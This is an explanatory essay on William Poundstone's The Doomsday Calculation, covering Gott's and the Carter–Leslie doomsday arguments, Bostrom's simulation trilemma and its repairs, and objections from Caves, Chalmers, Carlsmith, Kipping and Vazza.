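# William Poundstone on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument

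## What The Doomsday Calculation argues about human extinction

In his simulation argument, published in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is almost certainly true: civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate people, they almost never choose to, or we live in a simulation. The science writer William Poundstone presented the argument to general readers in *The Doomsday Calculation*, which came out in the United States in June 2019 and in Britain as *How to Predict Everything*.

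Poundstone discusses simulations only in the second half of the book. The first half, according to Leon's (2020) review for the bookseller NHBS, covers the doomsday argument, in which one infers a higher probability of early extinction from our position among all the humans who will ever live. In the second half, Poundstone applies the same kind of reasoning to other questions, such as whether a physics experiment could destroy the universe and why nobody has found extraterrestrials. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, and Leon enjoyed it but thought it lacked focus. A review excerpted in RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* (2019) praises Poundstone for arguing persuasively for one view and then for its opposite. This is fun to read, but it means he does not always hold the views he argues for.

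### Bayes' theorem and self-sampling

The doomsday argument has two working parts. One is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability, or how likely you thought hypothesis H was before seeing evidence E. P(H given E) is the posterior, or how likely you should think H is afterwards. The other part of the argument is self-sampling, which means reasoning as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. In *The Doomsday Calculation: FAQ*, a post on his website, Poundstone takes this group to be all humans who have existed or will exist.

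A raffle shows how the two combine. Suppose you know that the organizers sold either 100 tickets or 1,000, and your ticket is number 63. You had a 1 in 100 chance of getting that number in the small raffle and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the large one. If you initially thought the two sizes equally likely, you should now give the small raffle a probability of about 91%. Someone with good reason to expect a large raffle, who initially gave the small one only 5%, should raise that to about 34% after drawing the same ticket. Both people should move towards the small raffle, but their estimates still differ widely because they started with different probabilities. Much of the disagreement over doomsday is about whether you can get an answer without stating a starting probability.

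### Gott's Copernican method

J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, has a method for predicting how long something will last that seems to need no starting point. He thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Carlton Caves (2000) quotes his account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Nothing was special about the timing of the visit, so Gott treated it as a random moment in the Wall's life. A random visitor has a 50% chance of arriving in the middle two quarters of that life. At the start of this middle half, one quarter is over and three are left, so the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. Gott therefore gave even odds that the Wall had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. It came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

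A 95% confidence range leaves out only the first and last fortieth of the lifespan. The future therefore lies between 1/39 of the past, if 39/40 of the lifespan has passed, and 39 times the past, if only 1/40 has. For the Wall, that range is about two and a half months to 312 years. RetroForth's *Gott*, a programmer's reworking of examples from the book, places the Wall story on pages 14 to 18 and the 95% version on page 19, and calls the wider range "reasonable but uninteresting".

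The general rule is that something has a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least Y times its present age again. The rule is easy to reverse by mistake, and Poundstone seems to have done so in the example that opens the book. In 1993 Gott applied the method to the marriage of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, then about twelve years old. Poundstone's blog post *The Doomsday Calculation* (LACMA on Fire, 2019) says Gott predicted a 90 percent chance that the marriage would end "in as little as 1.3 years". With Y = 1/9, the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the marriage would last *at least* another 1.3 years. The couple divorced in August 1996, by which time the formula gave the marriage roughly a one in five chance of having ended. The divorce is compatible with Gott's prediction but is not strong evidence for his method.

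### The Carter–Leslie version

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument before Gott but was reluctant to discuss it widely, and encouraged the philosopher John Leslie to promote it. Their version works like the raffle, with people in place of tickets. You start with prior probabilities, based on what you know about wars, asteroids and so on, that humanity will die out soon or that it will spread through the galaxy and last for ages. You then consider your birth rank, your number in the order of all human births, which is roughly 100 billion for people alive now. That rank is ordinary if humanity ends soon, but extremely early if trillions upon trillions of people are still to come. Your rank is therefore evidence for the shorter future, and you raise your probability of early extinction, an increase called the doomsday shift.

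Someone who starts out very confident of a long future may still be fairly confident after the shift. Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that Leslie was careful about this. Leslie also thought we could improve our chances by reducing the risks, and hoped the argument would encourage people to do so.

The Carter–Leslie and Gott versions are both called "the doomsday argument", but they can shift estimates of humanity's future in opposite directions. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), point out that the Carter–Leslie shift is always towards an earlier end, whatever your prior. Gott's method does not use your prior, so someone who thought that intelligent life had almost no hope of lasting another million years would become *more* optimistic by adopting his figures.

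### Where the 760 years come from

Poundstone's main estimate applies Gott's method with Y = 1, which gives even odds that humanity's future is at least as long as its past, measured in births. *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for Vox (Poundstone, 2019), takes about 100 billion as the number of people born so far, which gives a 50% chance that no more than another 100 billion will follow. At about 130 million births a year, that would take 769 years, which Poundstone gives as about 760, though the difference hardly matters with inputs this rough. On page 271 of *The Doomsday Calculation* he calls the figure his "standard answer" and a "median birth-clock Copernican prediction". He is surprised at how often people react to it with relief.

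The estimate depends far more on whether one counts years or births than on rounding. Gott has also applied the method to the age of *Homo sapiens* in years. Taking that age as 200,000 years, he gets a 95% range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years, with even odds of extinction within another 200,000 years. Poundstone's inputs, which count births, give a range of about 20 years to 30,000 years under the same 95% formula. The case for counting births is that population has grown so much that most people so far have lived late in human history, so a random human is not equally likely to have lived in every century. As Bostrom explains, you can treat every point on the scale as equally likely only if each unit stands for one person.

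Estimates of past births also vary. Bostrom uses 60 billion, and Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion. At 130 million births a year, these estimates would put the even-odds date about 460 and 900 years from now, respectively.

The 760-year figure also assumes that births continue at today's rate, which is a strong assumption over several centuries. The method gives a number of future births, and turning that into a date requires a population forecast. Poundstone credits the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen with the point that a sharp fall in the birth rate could postpone doomsday, but finds it hard to see this as good news, since the cause might be a catastrophe that left a handful of survivors. That seems too gloomy, because a stable population would also need far fewer births if people lived much longer. Bostrom notes that much longer lives or a much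 smaller population would make the same number of births compatible with millions of years of survival.

### Is Gott's version sound?

Poundstone writes in the FAQ that he at first thought the doomsday argument "completely nuts", a paradox that had to contain a mistake. He now holds that there is no "error" in Gott's version and that, given its modest assumptions, its predictions are valid statements of probability. He adds that the predictions aren't very shocking, because anyone who has thought seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI might be glad of even odds that humanity will survive another 760 years.

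Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, disputes that the assumptions are modest. He accepts that Gott's rule is exactly right when you know something is in progress but don't know its age. In that case you can't tell whether you are early or late, and every split between past and future is equally likely. But Gott needs the age to make a prediction, and learning the age changes the problem. On Caves's analysis, the age only rules out total lifespans shorter than itself, and you should keep the relative probabilities you already had for the rest. If you meet a woman on her 50th birthday, Gott's rule gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Nobody believes this, because everybody knows roughly how long people live.

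Caves also shows that the rule does hold for a known age if your prior probability for a total duration T falls off as 1/T², which amounts to knowing no characteristic timescale for the thing in question. Gott has defended a different prior, 1/T, combined with the assumption that your observation falls at random within the lifespan. Both approaches give the same predictions, and both assume ignorance of scale. The dispute is therefore more about when such ignorance is believable than about the algebra. Caves thinks it rarely is for human institutions, which depend on people with ordinary careers and lifespans.

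In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two to one in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. By his own rule, Gott should have expected to win $3,000. "I don't do bets," Gott told Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He added that the choice of old dogs was biased against him and that his formula would work for a dog picked at random from the full list. By the time Caves returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), all six dogs had died.

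Gott's answer is correct, but it weakens his best evidence. In 1993 he predicted ranges for how long 44 New York stage shows would last. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Amazing Facts' *Has a Computer Pinpointed When the World Will End?*, Poundstone reports that all 36 shows that closed within four years did so within Gott's ranges. But the 44 shows were sampled without regard to age, and Caves agrees that the rule must do well on average in that case. The ranges were also very wide, such as 100 days to 415 years for *Cats*. A good score on a list like this doesn't show that the rule works for a particular show or species whose age you know.

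Monton and Kierland think Caves is attacking a view Gott doesn't hold. Gott has said that evidence about how long a thing will last should override his formula, so the birthday party is no counterexample. They defend what they see as his core idea with a story about a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers. One geyser has been going for a few minutes and another for years. It seems natural to expect the second to go on longer, and the visitor would be astonished to see it stop just then. This reasoning is persuasive for geysers but would be less so for the iPhone, which had been on sale for about three weeks when Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) offered to bet against a formula that gave it only even odds of lasting about three more weeks.

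Gott's method can apply only where we lack other relevant information. If you knew of a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you wouldn't use its age to predict how long it will last. Bostrom objects that this restriction rules out the method's most famous application, human extinction, because we have plenty of other information about our species. Gott's side can correctly reply that we have no data on how long other intelligent species last. But we know a good deal about what might kill us, and Poundstone himself relies on that knowledge when he cites nuclear war and bioterrorism to make 760 years sound reasonable. Bostrom seems to have the stronger argument, and he calls Gott's version "incorrect" without qualification.

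His second complaint is that Gott ignores the evidence a tourist gets from finding the Berlin Wall standing. The tourist could have visited before it was built or after it fell, so finding it there is already some evidence that it lasts a long time. This problem largely goes away for human extinction if the reference class is just humans, because no human can be born before or after humanity exists.

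According to Leon, Poundstone includes Caves's point about characteristic durations in the book and also explains why he thinks twelve common refutations of the doomsday argument fail. His verdict on Gott is therefore best read as saying that the probabilities are right if you have no idea of the timescale. That is defensible, and Caves would agree with it, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 760 years for a species we know a lot about.

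In *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*, the statistician William Briggs rejects the Carter–Leslie version as well. If you draw ball number j from a bag of N numbered balls, he argues, you learn only that N is at least j. To say more, you need a list of possible totals from some other source. Briggs makes one up, with every total from 20 to 40 equally likely, and draws ball number 1. The probability of 20 balls is then 4.4% and that of 40 balls 1.5%. Small totals become more likely, but only because he supplied the list, which he calls cheating. In a note added on 27 June 2019, the day Poundstone's Wall Street Journal essay appeared, Briggs worried that the whole book might revolve around this error.

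Briggs is right that a birth rank alone can't give a date for extinction. But we know more about humanity than he does about his bag. He accepts that demographics, politics, epidemics and asteroid impacts all bear on how many people are still to come, and Leslie puts this kind of evidence into the prior. People will disagree about the numbers, but as Bostrom points out, the calculation will shift anyone who isn't already certain of the total towards smaller totals. The choice of prior therefore can't be what is wrong with the Carter–Leslie version. Bostrom thinks this version ultimately fails, but not "for any trivial reason" (quoted in Poundstone, p. 158).

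## Bostrom's trilemma and the probability that we are simulated

Poundstone uses Bayes' theorem and self-sampling to address questions including one that Kirkus Reviews quotes from the book: "Is the world we see real or a simulation?" Skeptic also listed the question for its June 2019 podcast interview, *Michael Shermer with William Poundstone* (2019), and promised answers that would be "provided … or at least considered".

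Poundstone writes that the modern simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a computer simulation, "is generally traced to" the computer scientist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram and his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* (p. 166). Wolfram presented it as something physicists could test, perhaps by looking for "pixelization" in subatomic physics. Quite a few reviewers thought he had become irrational.

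Bostrom's argument is older than Wolfram's book. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), a draft from May 2001 that he revised that November, already contained all three propositions. Only the 2003 journal version came out after Wolfram's book. Poundstone reports where people usually trace the hypothesis, so he isn't exactly wrong, but a reader could easily conclude that Bostrom built on Wolfram. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) gives a different history. Bostrom had written his doctorate on self-locating belief, or how to reason when you are unsure who or where you are, and had separately spent years thinking about future technology. He connected the two one evening on his way to the gym, when he was a lecturer at Yale.

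The two men also rely on different kinds of evidence. Wolfram's idea is about physics, and physicists have since proposed tests of it. Zohreh Davoudi of the University of Maryland has suggested that if simulators divided space into a grid, high-energy cosmic rays might arrive from preferred directions. Telescopes have detected no such effect, she told *Scientific American* in "Do We Live in a Simulation?", and an unsimulated universe could have a grid too. Bostrom's argument is about the relative numbers of simulated and unsimulated people. It doesn't assume a grid, so the failure to find one weakens it little. He doubts that simulators would bother with a uniform grid across the whole observable universe when they only need to convince the people inside.

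### Deriving the trilemma

In Bostrom's terms, a posthuman civilization has most of the technology that physical law and available resources allow. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the whole mental history of a civilization's forebears, or of people like them. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calculates what fraction of all people with human-type experiences live in ancestor-simulations. He calls it f_sim, and it depends on three quantities:

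- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations and have the means to do so.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.

Imagine 1,000 human-level civilizations, each with H people before the posthuman stage. That makes 1,000 × H unsimulated people. Of these civilizations, 1,000 × f_P × f_I go on to run simulations. Each runs N_I of them with H people in each, which makes 1,000 × f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated people. When you divide the simulated people by the total, the 1,000 and the H cancel:

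f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated histories for every real one. Suppose that one posthuman civilization in a hundred is interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01) and that each runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000). If a tenth of civilizations become posthuman, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and f_sim is about 0.999. If only one civilization in a billion becomes posthuman, f_sim is about 0.00001, so roughly one person in 100,000 is simulated.

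Bostrom expects N_I to be far larger than a million, because a posthuman civilization could run huge numbers of simulations with a tiny share of its computing power. The larger N_I is, the smaller f_P or f_I has to be to keep f_sim away from 1. For simulated people to be a minority, f_P × f_I must be below 1/N_I. If N_I is a million, at least one of the two fractions has to be below one in a thousand. If N_I is a trillion, at least one has to be below one in a million. So for a huge N_I, at least one of these must be true:

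1. f_P ≈ 0: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. f_I ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1: almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

This is the simulation argument, or trilemma. Bostrom does not conclude from it that we live in a simulation. You can accept the whole argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, as long as you are willing to believe one of the first two propositions. (He also takes for granted strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, which is why Poundstone suggests on page 173 that it should perhaps be called a "quadrilemma".)

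### The 2011 repair

The formula contains a mistake that nobody seems to have noticed for eight years. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, point out that it uses the same average population, H, for civilizations that run simulations and civilizations that don't. Suppose there are only two civilizations. One has a trillion people and dies out. The other has a billion people, becomes posthuman and simulates its own history 100 times. The formula gives 50 simulated histories for every real one and an f_sim of 98%. But there are 100 billion simulated people and just over a trillion unsimulated ones, so the true figure is about 9%. All three propositions are therefore false in this example: half of all civilizations became posthuman, all of those ran simulations, and most people are still unsimulated.

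Their first repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilization don't differ astronomically in population, though a factor of up to a million is fine. If civilizations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they start running them, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion people to break the argument. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, by which time one would expect a species to have died out or become posthuman.

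The second repair is to count only people at our point in history. One way to do this is to count only the person whose birth was the billionth closest in time to the first one-megahertz processor. Any history with such a processor and at least a billion births contains exactly one such person, however long it lasts. If most histories are simulated, most of these people are too, and the number of other people in the long unsimulated histories no longer matters.

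Wehr (2017) argues that both repairs still contain errors, which turned up in an attempt to write them out in formal logic. Wehr fixed the errors but found the results "much less impressive". The first repair at least looks safe in outline, since a factor of a million leaves a large margin for error. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, raises what may be a bigger problem in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book. The formula leaves out people with experiences like ours who live outside simulations but after the posthuman stage, such as humans whom posthumans raise on other planets to re-enact history. The argument works only if simulated people outnumber them as well. That is plausible if simulation takes fewer resources, but it is an extra assumption.

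### From the fraction to your own case

So far this is only a claim about what fraction of people are simulated. To get to a claim about you, Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no further evidence about which group you are in, your credence (your degree of confidence) that you are simulated should be x:

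Cr(SIM given f_sim = x) = x

He compares this to a genetic sequence in junk DNA that x% of the population carry and that has no noticeable effects. Unless someone has sequenced your DNA, you should be x% confident that you carry it. The carriers all have different lives and thoughts from you, but that doesn't matter, because none of the differences are related to the sequence.

His other illustration is a bet. In a world where almost everyone is simulated, almost everyone wins if they all bet that they are simulated and loses if they all bet that they aren't. The principle is also weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument, because it applies only when you don't know which group you belong to.

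Some philosophers reject even this much. Brian Weatherson has argued that your evidence may include the world around you as well as your experiences. If you are looking at a real desk, you would then have evidence that someone looking at a simulated desk lacks, even if your experiences are the same. Chalmers replies with an example. Suppose you know that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms, and you are looking at a real one. You should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram, because you know how common holograms are and can't tell the difference. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to desks.

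Chalmers finds a gap in the logic of the trilemma when (3) is worded as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", as it is in Bostrom's abstract. If almost everyone is simulated but you have no idea of this, then (1) and (2) are false, yet you have no reason to be confident that you are simulated. The argument instead shows that you should be highly confident that either something prevents large numbers of simulations or you are in one. This small correction matters for anyone who wants to turn the argument into a probability.

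### Couldn't we just be early?

Joe Rogan spent much of a September 2019 podcast pressing Bostrom on a "fourth option", that we may be living before any simulations exist. Bostrom agrees that we could be early, but asks how likely that is. If simulated people will eventually outnumber unsimulated ones by a huge margin, and nobody can tell which generation they belong to, then almost everyone who guesses "early" will be wrong. Knowing the date doesn't help, since people in a simulated twenty-first century would also think they were living in the twenty-first century.

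This works against the simple version of the objection. A better version is that simulations in *our* future can't contain us, because we or our descendants will have created them. Chalmers thinks this version has some merit. If he created a trillion simulated people who had no experience of creating anyone, he would know that he wasn't one of them. He therefore excludes simulations that we create from the count, and asks whether most of the other people with experiences like ours are simulated.

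He thinks the argument survives the change, but the change opens another way out. We might be the only unsimulated people like us in the universe, and then only one civilization would have to die out or lose interest for there to be no simulations. That is much easier to believe than nearly every civilization doing so.

### Carlsmith's objection

The bland indifference principle applies only if nothing you know bears on whether you are simulated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that we do know something relevant if we take the usual story about the future at face value. Suppose a future government allows simulations only of squid-people with tentacle arms. Even if simulated people vastly outnumber real ones, you can see that you have no tentacles, so you aren't one of them. Suppose instead that our descendants simulate humans and try hard to get the history right, but have no record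 of which books you own. None of the people they simulate will see your bookshelf. If you believe this story, you can tell from your books that you aren't simulated, just as you could tell from your arms in the first case.

Carlsmith doesn't think owning the right books shows you are real, and he calls this sort of objection "cheatsy". But he complains that Bostrom's principle includes no rule for deciding which facts to ignore. Bostrom compares us only with people who have human-type experiences, so he treats being human as relevant and owning those particular books as irrelevant.

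His repair is to compare whole possible worlds before looking at any evidence. Suppose a world has one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one person in it has your experiences. Before observing anything, you have no more reason to expect that person in the real century than in any one of the simulations. So there are ten equally likely versions of this world, and in nine of them the person with your experiences is simulated. Your actual experiences fit all ten, so they give you no reason to prefer the version where you are real. If you give a 5% probability to being a real person in such a world, you have to give at least 45% to being a simulated one. With millions of simulations instead of nine, you can give almost no probability to being a real person in such a world, though you can still doubt that anyone will run so many.

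Chalmers makes a similar argument. If you press a red button and create a trillion people who each remember pressing a green one, you know you aren't one of them. But you might be one of a trillion people who remember pressing a red button and were created by someone with a green one.

The repaired version has problems, which Carlsmith acknowledges. It requires judging which worlds were equally likely to begin with, and this is difficult when the worlds differ in more than who is simulated. If you also compare worlds with different numbers of people, you could end up nearly certain that you are simulated even if all the scientific evidence were against simulations, because you can always imagine a world with enough simulations to outweigh that evidence. Carlsmith is wary of the whole approach for this reason. Still, the comparison between ten versions of the same world seems sound, and it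 is enough to support Bostrom's step from f_sim to the probability that you are simulated.

### How likely is it that we are simulated?

Chalmers points out that your credence in being simulated should equal the *expected* value of f_sim, averaged over everything you think might be true. If f_sim is close to 0 or 1, this is roughly the probability you give to the third proposition. The argument doesn't supply that probability. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" between the three propositions, which would give the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. In 2007 he told The New York Times that his "gut feeling, and it's nothing more than that" was 20%. By 2025 he would say only that the hypothesis has a "substantial probability", partly to avoid suggesting more precision than he has. He notes that people often accept the argument and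 find it obvious which proposition is true, but they pick different ones, and he thinks many of them are overconfident. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, gives Chalmers's estimate as roughly 25%.

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping put the probability that we are simulated at just under 50%. According to Scientific American, he merged the first two propositions into a single hypothesis that there are no simulations, and gave this and the simulation hypothesis a prior probability of one half each. He then considered the fact that we have not created any conscious simulations. We should expect this if there are no simulations. Most people should also expect it if there are many, because simulations running inside other simulations have less and less computing power, and most simulated worlds can't support any of their own.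 The evidence therefore favors the hypothesis that there are no simulations only very slightly.

Kipping's answer thus comes almost entirely from his starting assumption. Bostrom told Scientific American that one could just as well give the three original propositions equal probability, which would put the simulation hypothesis at about one in three. Kipping thinks Occam's razor should count against such an elaborate hypothesis. His calculation is more informative about how the odds would change if we created a conscious simulation. That would rule out the no-simulations hypothesis, and on his figures we would then almost certainly be simulated.

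In 2016 Elon Musk put the odds that we live in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating, at "one in billions". Kipping commented that Musk is right if you assume that the first two propositions are false. But you would have to be extraordinarily sure that they are false to reach Musk's figure. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that nearly all civilizations die out before they can run simulations should give base reality a probability of about 1% or more, which is millions of times higher than Musk's.

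An argument by the philosopher Teruji Thomas would move the answer back towards Musk's. Riley Harris's *Summary* of it starts by supposing that we are not simulated. Our descendants might then run a very large number of simulations of worlds like ours. If there is a 1% chance that they run a million, the expected ratio of simulated to real people is about 10,000 to 1. Thomas proves that, given some assumptions about our evidence, the odds that we are simulated are at least this high.

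Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to keep the 1%. This is the probability, given that we are real, that we live in a world that will be full of simulations, and the simulation argument is a reason to think that real people hardly ever live in such a world. Someone who accepts that reasoning can make the 1% far smaller, and then need not conclude that we are simulated.

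## What the argument assumes about computers, minds and posthuman civilizations

Musk and Bostrom both base their odds on the assumption that a computer program could contain people. Poundstone's main addition to the argument is to treat this assumption as another point on which the argument could fail. He suggests a "quadrilemma" in which strong AI is "the fourth leg of the stool" (p. 173), though strictly the fourth option is that strong AI is false. He adds that most people who follow the argument also take strong AI for granted.

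Philosophers usually use "strong AI" to mean that a computer could have a mind, while other writers use it to mean human-level ability. Craft (2016), in *Stronger The Architects of a New Intelligence*, uses the term for a synthetic intelligence as flexible and adaptable as any human. Poundstone's remark makes sense on either reading. Bostrom needs both, because simulated people have to act like us and have experiences like ours. Chalmers lists the two possible failures separately, as "Intelligent sims are impossible" and "Conscious sims are impossible".

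If no computer can be conscious, all three of Bostrom's propositions can be false. Suppose half of all civilizations become posthuman, and each of these runs a million detailed simulations of its ancestors. The first two propositions are then false, because many civilizations survive to become posthuman and those that do are still interested in running simulations. The third is false as well, because the simulated people behave as we do but have no experiences, so nobody with experiences like ours is simulated.

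Someone who sets aside 30% for the possibility that computers can't be conscious, and divides the rest evenly among Bostrom's three propositions, gives the simulation hypothesis about 23% instead of a third.

Bostrom states the assumption openly. His 2003 paper has a section on substrate-independence, the thesis that conscious experience depends on the right computation and not on biological tissue. He calls it "not entirely uncontroversial" and then takes it as given. Chalmers thinks it fairly arbitrary to assume this but treat extinction as an option in the conclusion, and would list them all as options. This seems right, and it supports Poundstone, because readers can easily forget an assumption made on page two by the time they are dividing up probabilities.

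### Could a simulated brain be conscious?

Bostrom assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. This is a weaker assumption than that any program that passes for human is conscious. It also allows chemicals smaller than a synapse to matter, as long as they affect experience only by affecting the computation.

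The usual argument for this imagines replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson asks whether there is some magical moment at which your consciousness would disappear. That moment would be hard to identify. A gradual fading would be almost as strange, because the chips send the same signals as the neurons did, so you would keep insisting that nothing had changed.

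This is a good argument that neurons aren't special, but it is weaker support for simulation. The chips in the story take the neurons' places and affect each other in the same pattern, whereas a simulation might run on a processor that updates a long list of numbers. Going from the chips to such a processor takes another step, which critics dispute.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The man gives fluent answers without understanding them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He made the same point about brain simulation by imagining a man who opens and closes water valves in the pattern of a Chinese speaker's firing neurons. Searle also argued that computation isn't a physical property like mass, because voltages in a chip count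 as ones and zeros only when somebody reads them that way, whereas pain doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that the man in the Chinese room is only part of the system, and that a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. They can also point out that the causal relations between a computer's voltages are plain physical facts. But it isn't obvious that facts of this kind produce experience, and a 30% probability that they don't seems reasonable.

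Progress in AI has done much more to settle what computers can do than whether they understand. In 2016 Craft wrote that no existing AI began to approach the all-purpose intelligence of a human child, a claim nobody could sensibly make today. This progress does not answer Searle's objection. *AI prediction case study 3* reports that he is very clear that his thought experiment puts no limit on how well AI can perform, and that even a computer with all the behavior of a human being would not thereby show true understanding. Someone who agrees with him could see AI surpass people at everything and remain just as skeptical about simulated minds.

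### How much computing power would it take?

Bostrom gives two kinds of estimate for a human brain. The lower one, 10^14 operations per second, starts from the retina. Engineers have reproduced its contrast enhancement in silicon, so they know roughly what a piece of nervous tissue costs to imitate, and one can scale this up to the whole brain. The higher one, 10^16 to 10^17, comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. To get the cost of everyone's mental life so far, he multiplies:

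100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

This comes to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is too low by a factor of about 15.

The mistake doesn't weaken the argument. Bostrom cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, using designs that engineers already understand in principle. He says it could run an ancestor-simulation by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. The corrected figure is up to 15 millionths. Even then, the computer could run about 67,000 complete human histories every second, or two trillion a year. If a brain needed a million times more computation than his highest estimate, the computer could still run about two million a year.

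These figures cover only brains, but simulated people also need a world to live in. Bostrom agrees that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. But the simulators only have to stop people from noticing anything wrong. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody uses one. They can tell when someone is about to look by reading the simulated brains. If they make a mistake, they can edit the memory of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds and try again.

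Computers are an exception because people build them to exploit microscopic events and then check the results, so a simulation may have to represent every logic gate. Bostrom notes that our machines could eventually take more computing power to simulate than our nervous systems would.

Chalmers is more cautious about shortcuts in simulating the environment. If a bowl of ice melts with nobody watching, a simple model of the water's temperature will do. If someone films it for later analysis, the model has to be far more detailed. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and a scientist could in principle detect from them that the model was simplified. Simulators who control what people observe, and when, can simplify more. The computing power needed for the environment is therefore much less certain than the power needed for the brains, though Bostrom's estimate leaves a great deal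 to spare.

### Vazza's energy calculation

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, thinks physics rules the whole thing out. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, combines two limits. One is the greatest amount of information that a region of space can contain. The other is the least energy it takes to erase a bit, which depends on temperature. He generously lets the computer run at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space. He works through three cases:

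| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (joules) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, down to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 | 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth, down to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 | Enough to pull the Milky Way apart |
| The Earth, at low resolution | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

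The Planck length is about 10^-33 centimeters, far smaller than anything physicists can measure. The first case is hopeless, and the second is nearly as bad because the simulator has to repeat roughly the same amount of computation for every step forward in time.

The low-resolution case is more interesting, because a fairly advanced civilization might have enough energy to set it up. Vazza bases the resolution on neutrinos, which pass right through the planet and have been detected at energies of around 10^17 electronvolts. To include them, a simulation must resolve details of about 10^-21 centimeters and divide each second into some 2 × 10^31 time steps. The fastest computer that physics seems to allow is a black hole, and Vazza calculates that even this would need at least 4.2 × 10^13 seconds to simulate one second on Earth. He converts this to 14 million years, but the correct figure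 is about 1.3 million. At the black hole's lowest working temperature, simulating one second would take about 100 million years.

Vazza also tries much coarser time steps of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured. By his formula, a simulated second then takes between three minutes and three and a half hours. The people inside couldn't tell that this is slower than real time, though Vazza counts it as a failure. The energy is a bigger problem, because running the simulation slowly spreads the energy use over a longer period without reducing the total. He puts the power needed in this case at up to 10^40 watts, about as much as the brightest quasars give off.

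Bostrom replied in his 2025 FAQ that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume that a simulation has to be fully comprehensive. This completely answers the first two cases, which Bostrom had either called infeasible in 2003 or did not need. It is less fair to the third, since Vazza was deliberately looking for a less demanding version.

Still, the less demanding version differs from Bostrom's because it tracks every part of the planet at the resolution of a neutrino, all the time, including rock that nobody will ever see. That takes about 4 × 10^82 operations per simulated second. Bostrom's highest figure for all the brains in human history is 1.5 × 10^37. Nearly all of the difference comes from computing the neutrinos' paths instead of making up the detector's readings. Vazza grants in a footnote that a simulator could feed astronomers fake data for a "modest amount of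 extra computing resources". If simulators can fake what a telescope records, it is hard to see why they couldn't fake what a neutrino detector records.

In his conclusion, Vazza accepts that physics can't easily rule out a simulation of a single person's brain, with everything else a hallucination. This does little to help Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom calculates that one-person simulations would have to outnumber full ones by about 100 billion to one before they contained most simulated people. If many brains are simulated, Vazza says, a shared and consistent world "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the planet once people do experiments, but he gives no calculation for this.

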